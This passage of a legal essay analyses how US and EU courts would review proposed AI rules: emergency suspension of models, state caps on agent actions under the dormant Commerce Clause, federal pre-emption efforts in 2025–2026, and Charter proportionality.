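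A developer that has only planned a model is closer to the lecturer. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to protect its interest, though they expect developers to argue that the money they have already spent gives them an entitlement. Once training ends, the developer owns the weights, probably as a trade secret, but it has no right to release them without a licence if a statute requires one. It would gain that right when it receives the licence, or earlier if the statute obliges officials to license every model that passes certain tests. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state when the entitlement begins and to let licences expire, so that nobody acquires a permanent entitlement.

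Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much of a hearing the developer gets by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's needs. In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy rotten poultry before its owner could object. The order against Fable shows why weighing these factors can be difficult. The government said the danger was urgent, but Anthropic said officials had offered only spoken evidence, which made a mistake more likely.

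The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for such cases. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allows. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections are much better than those Anthropic got, but a provisional order could still end before any judge ruled on it, as the Fable order did.

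Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. State legislators had been moving away from shutdown requirements, and CSIS found that none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept the shutdown duty from SB 1047.

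### A state cap on a national system

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened one argument against state AI laws, that a state may not control business outside its borders. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. It imports almost all its pork, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. Pork producers used the argument to challenge the ban, but all nine justices refused to adopt it as a general rule, since many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere.

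The producers also argued that the law failed the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its burden on trade clearly outweighed any local benefit. They lost that argument by five votes to four. But six justices were willing to keep using the test against laws that don't discriminate, so an AI company could still make the same argument.

A state's limit on AI actions would be easier to defend if it counted only actions that affect people, accounts or computers in that state. Suppose Oregon instead limited an operator to 10 actions a second across the whole country. The law would slow a Texas company's payments to other Texans. In *Ross*, the majority distinguished California's law, which regulated only pork sold in California, from one that directly regulates deals with no connection to the state.

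The narrower version has practical problems. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a cautious operator might treat every unknown recipient as an Oregonian and slow its mail everywhere. The operator would cite this as a burden under *Pike*, and Oregon would answer that pork producers also had to change how they ran farms in other states. If all 50 states adopted the narrower cap, a national operator could take 500 actions a second without exceeding any state's limit. The narrower cap is therefore easier to defend but less effective at containing a fault.

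Florida's attorney general has asked to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). This request is broader than any of the sample rules. Such an order would halt work in California on products that people use in every state, and OpenAI could argue that it goes well beyond what *Ross* allowed. An order that stopped OpenAI from offering an unsafe product to Floridians would be easier to defend.

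### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but it has not passed a general law that does so for AI. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts, the order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge states' AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win its challenges in court.

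The Justice Department's main test came in Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required developers to take reasonable care to keep their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it made companies guard against unintended racial disparities while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

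That argument would not work against a rate cap, which does not refer to race or sex. The president had told the task force to rely on the Commerce Clause and pre-emption, among other theories, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled. In August the department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, but that ban regulates outputs. In November the department announced a separate task force, which coordinates the department's own enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

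The administration's other moves have no more force against a state cap. In a March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC, a privacy group, told the Commission that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts in any case, and after *Loper Bright* judges would decide for themselves whether the federal statute conflicts with a state law.

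Congress is therefore the more serious threat to state limits. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, opposed that draft but said that a version with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that the two introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Its targets include SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

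Most of the sample rules would survive that bill. It preserves state laws on how companies deploy and use AI, which should cover the rate cap and the approval rule. The copies threshold would lose any duty to commission a safety audit but could keep a duty to have an off switch. The launch cap is less certain to survive. It falls outside the three areas, but because it restricts developers directly, they could argue that it interferes with the federal scheme.

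On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach called "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Deciding would be easy if both laws capped the same thing, since a limit of five actions a second is stricter than a limit of ten. Comparing a federal audit requirement with a state rule requiring human approval would be much harder.

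The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in LegiScan's latest record (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control. Some senators want to move in the opposite direction with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December 2025 order (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). Many states also want federal rules, and in September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026).

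The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 may already restrict state caps. It overrides most state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, apart from rules against deception, so it would probably override a state cap that covered only agents' marketing emails. A cap on all outside actions is more likely to survive, because the Act doesn't override state laws that aren't specific to email.

### Review in Europe

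European courts would examine the same rules under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights only if it is clear, leaves their essence intact and is proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court asks whether the law pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

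The court does not begin by sorting laws into content-based and neutral ones. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU suspended broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT. An American court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to a law that silenced a broadcaster because of its propaganda. The EU's General Court upheld the suspension that July in *RT France v Council*, partly because it was temporary. A court still considers what people say when it weighs the burden, and it protects political speech more than advertising.

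A neutral rule can face a stricter test in Europe than in the United States. US intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive measure, whereas EU law forbids a measure if a less burdensome one would be equally effective. Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so even a cap on payments to suppliers would need a proportionate reason. In practice, EU courts often narrow this difference by giving legislators wide discretion on complex economic and technical questions, though they look more closely at serious limits on fundamental rights such as free expression and privacy.

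The copies threshold would probably pass review in Europe. Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, arguing that the duties attached to it violated its freedom to do business and freedom of expression, among other rights. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. It accepted that the duties could be costly, but held that legislators could reasonably expect very large marketplaces to pose greater risks, such as exposing many people to illegal goods.

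European and American law differ most on exemptions from the rate cap. In the United States, exempting news would probably make the cap content-based and expose it to strict scrutiny. A European legislature could defend the exemption on the grounds that it makes the cap less burdensome and that the Charter expressly protects media freedom. It would still have to explain why a newspaper may send an alert at once while a charity has to wait to send an appeal.

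A European court would probably accept the approval rule for large payments but not for everything an agent publishes. The news site with 5,000 translations a day could argue that a milder rule would do. The AI Act has such a rule, which requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That rule would be a problem in the United States because it applies to certain topics and compels speech.

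The launch cap's legality would depend on whether a staged launch protects people as well as a flat limit of one million users. If it does, the flat limit fails the test of necessity. The state could reply that ten million users on the eleventh day is too many if a fault takes three weeks to appear.

The EU restricts what a single member state may do more than the United States restricts a single state. In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms based in other member states. EU law normally leaves the regulation of an online service to its home country, with exceptions for measures against a particular service. France would therefore have difficulty applying its own rate cap to an agent service run from Dublin, even for messages to people in France. Oregon could probably apply such a cap to a service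 run from Texas, as long as the cap counted only what happened in Oregon.
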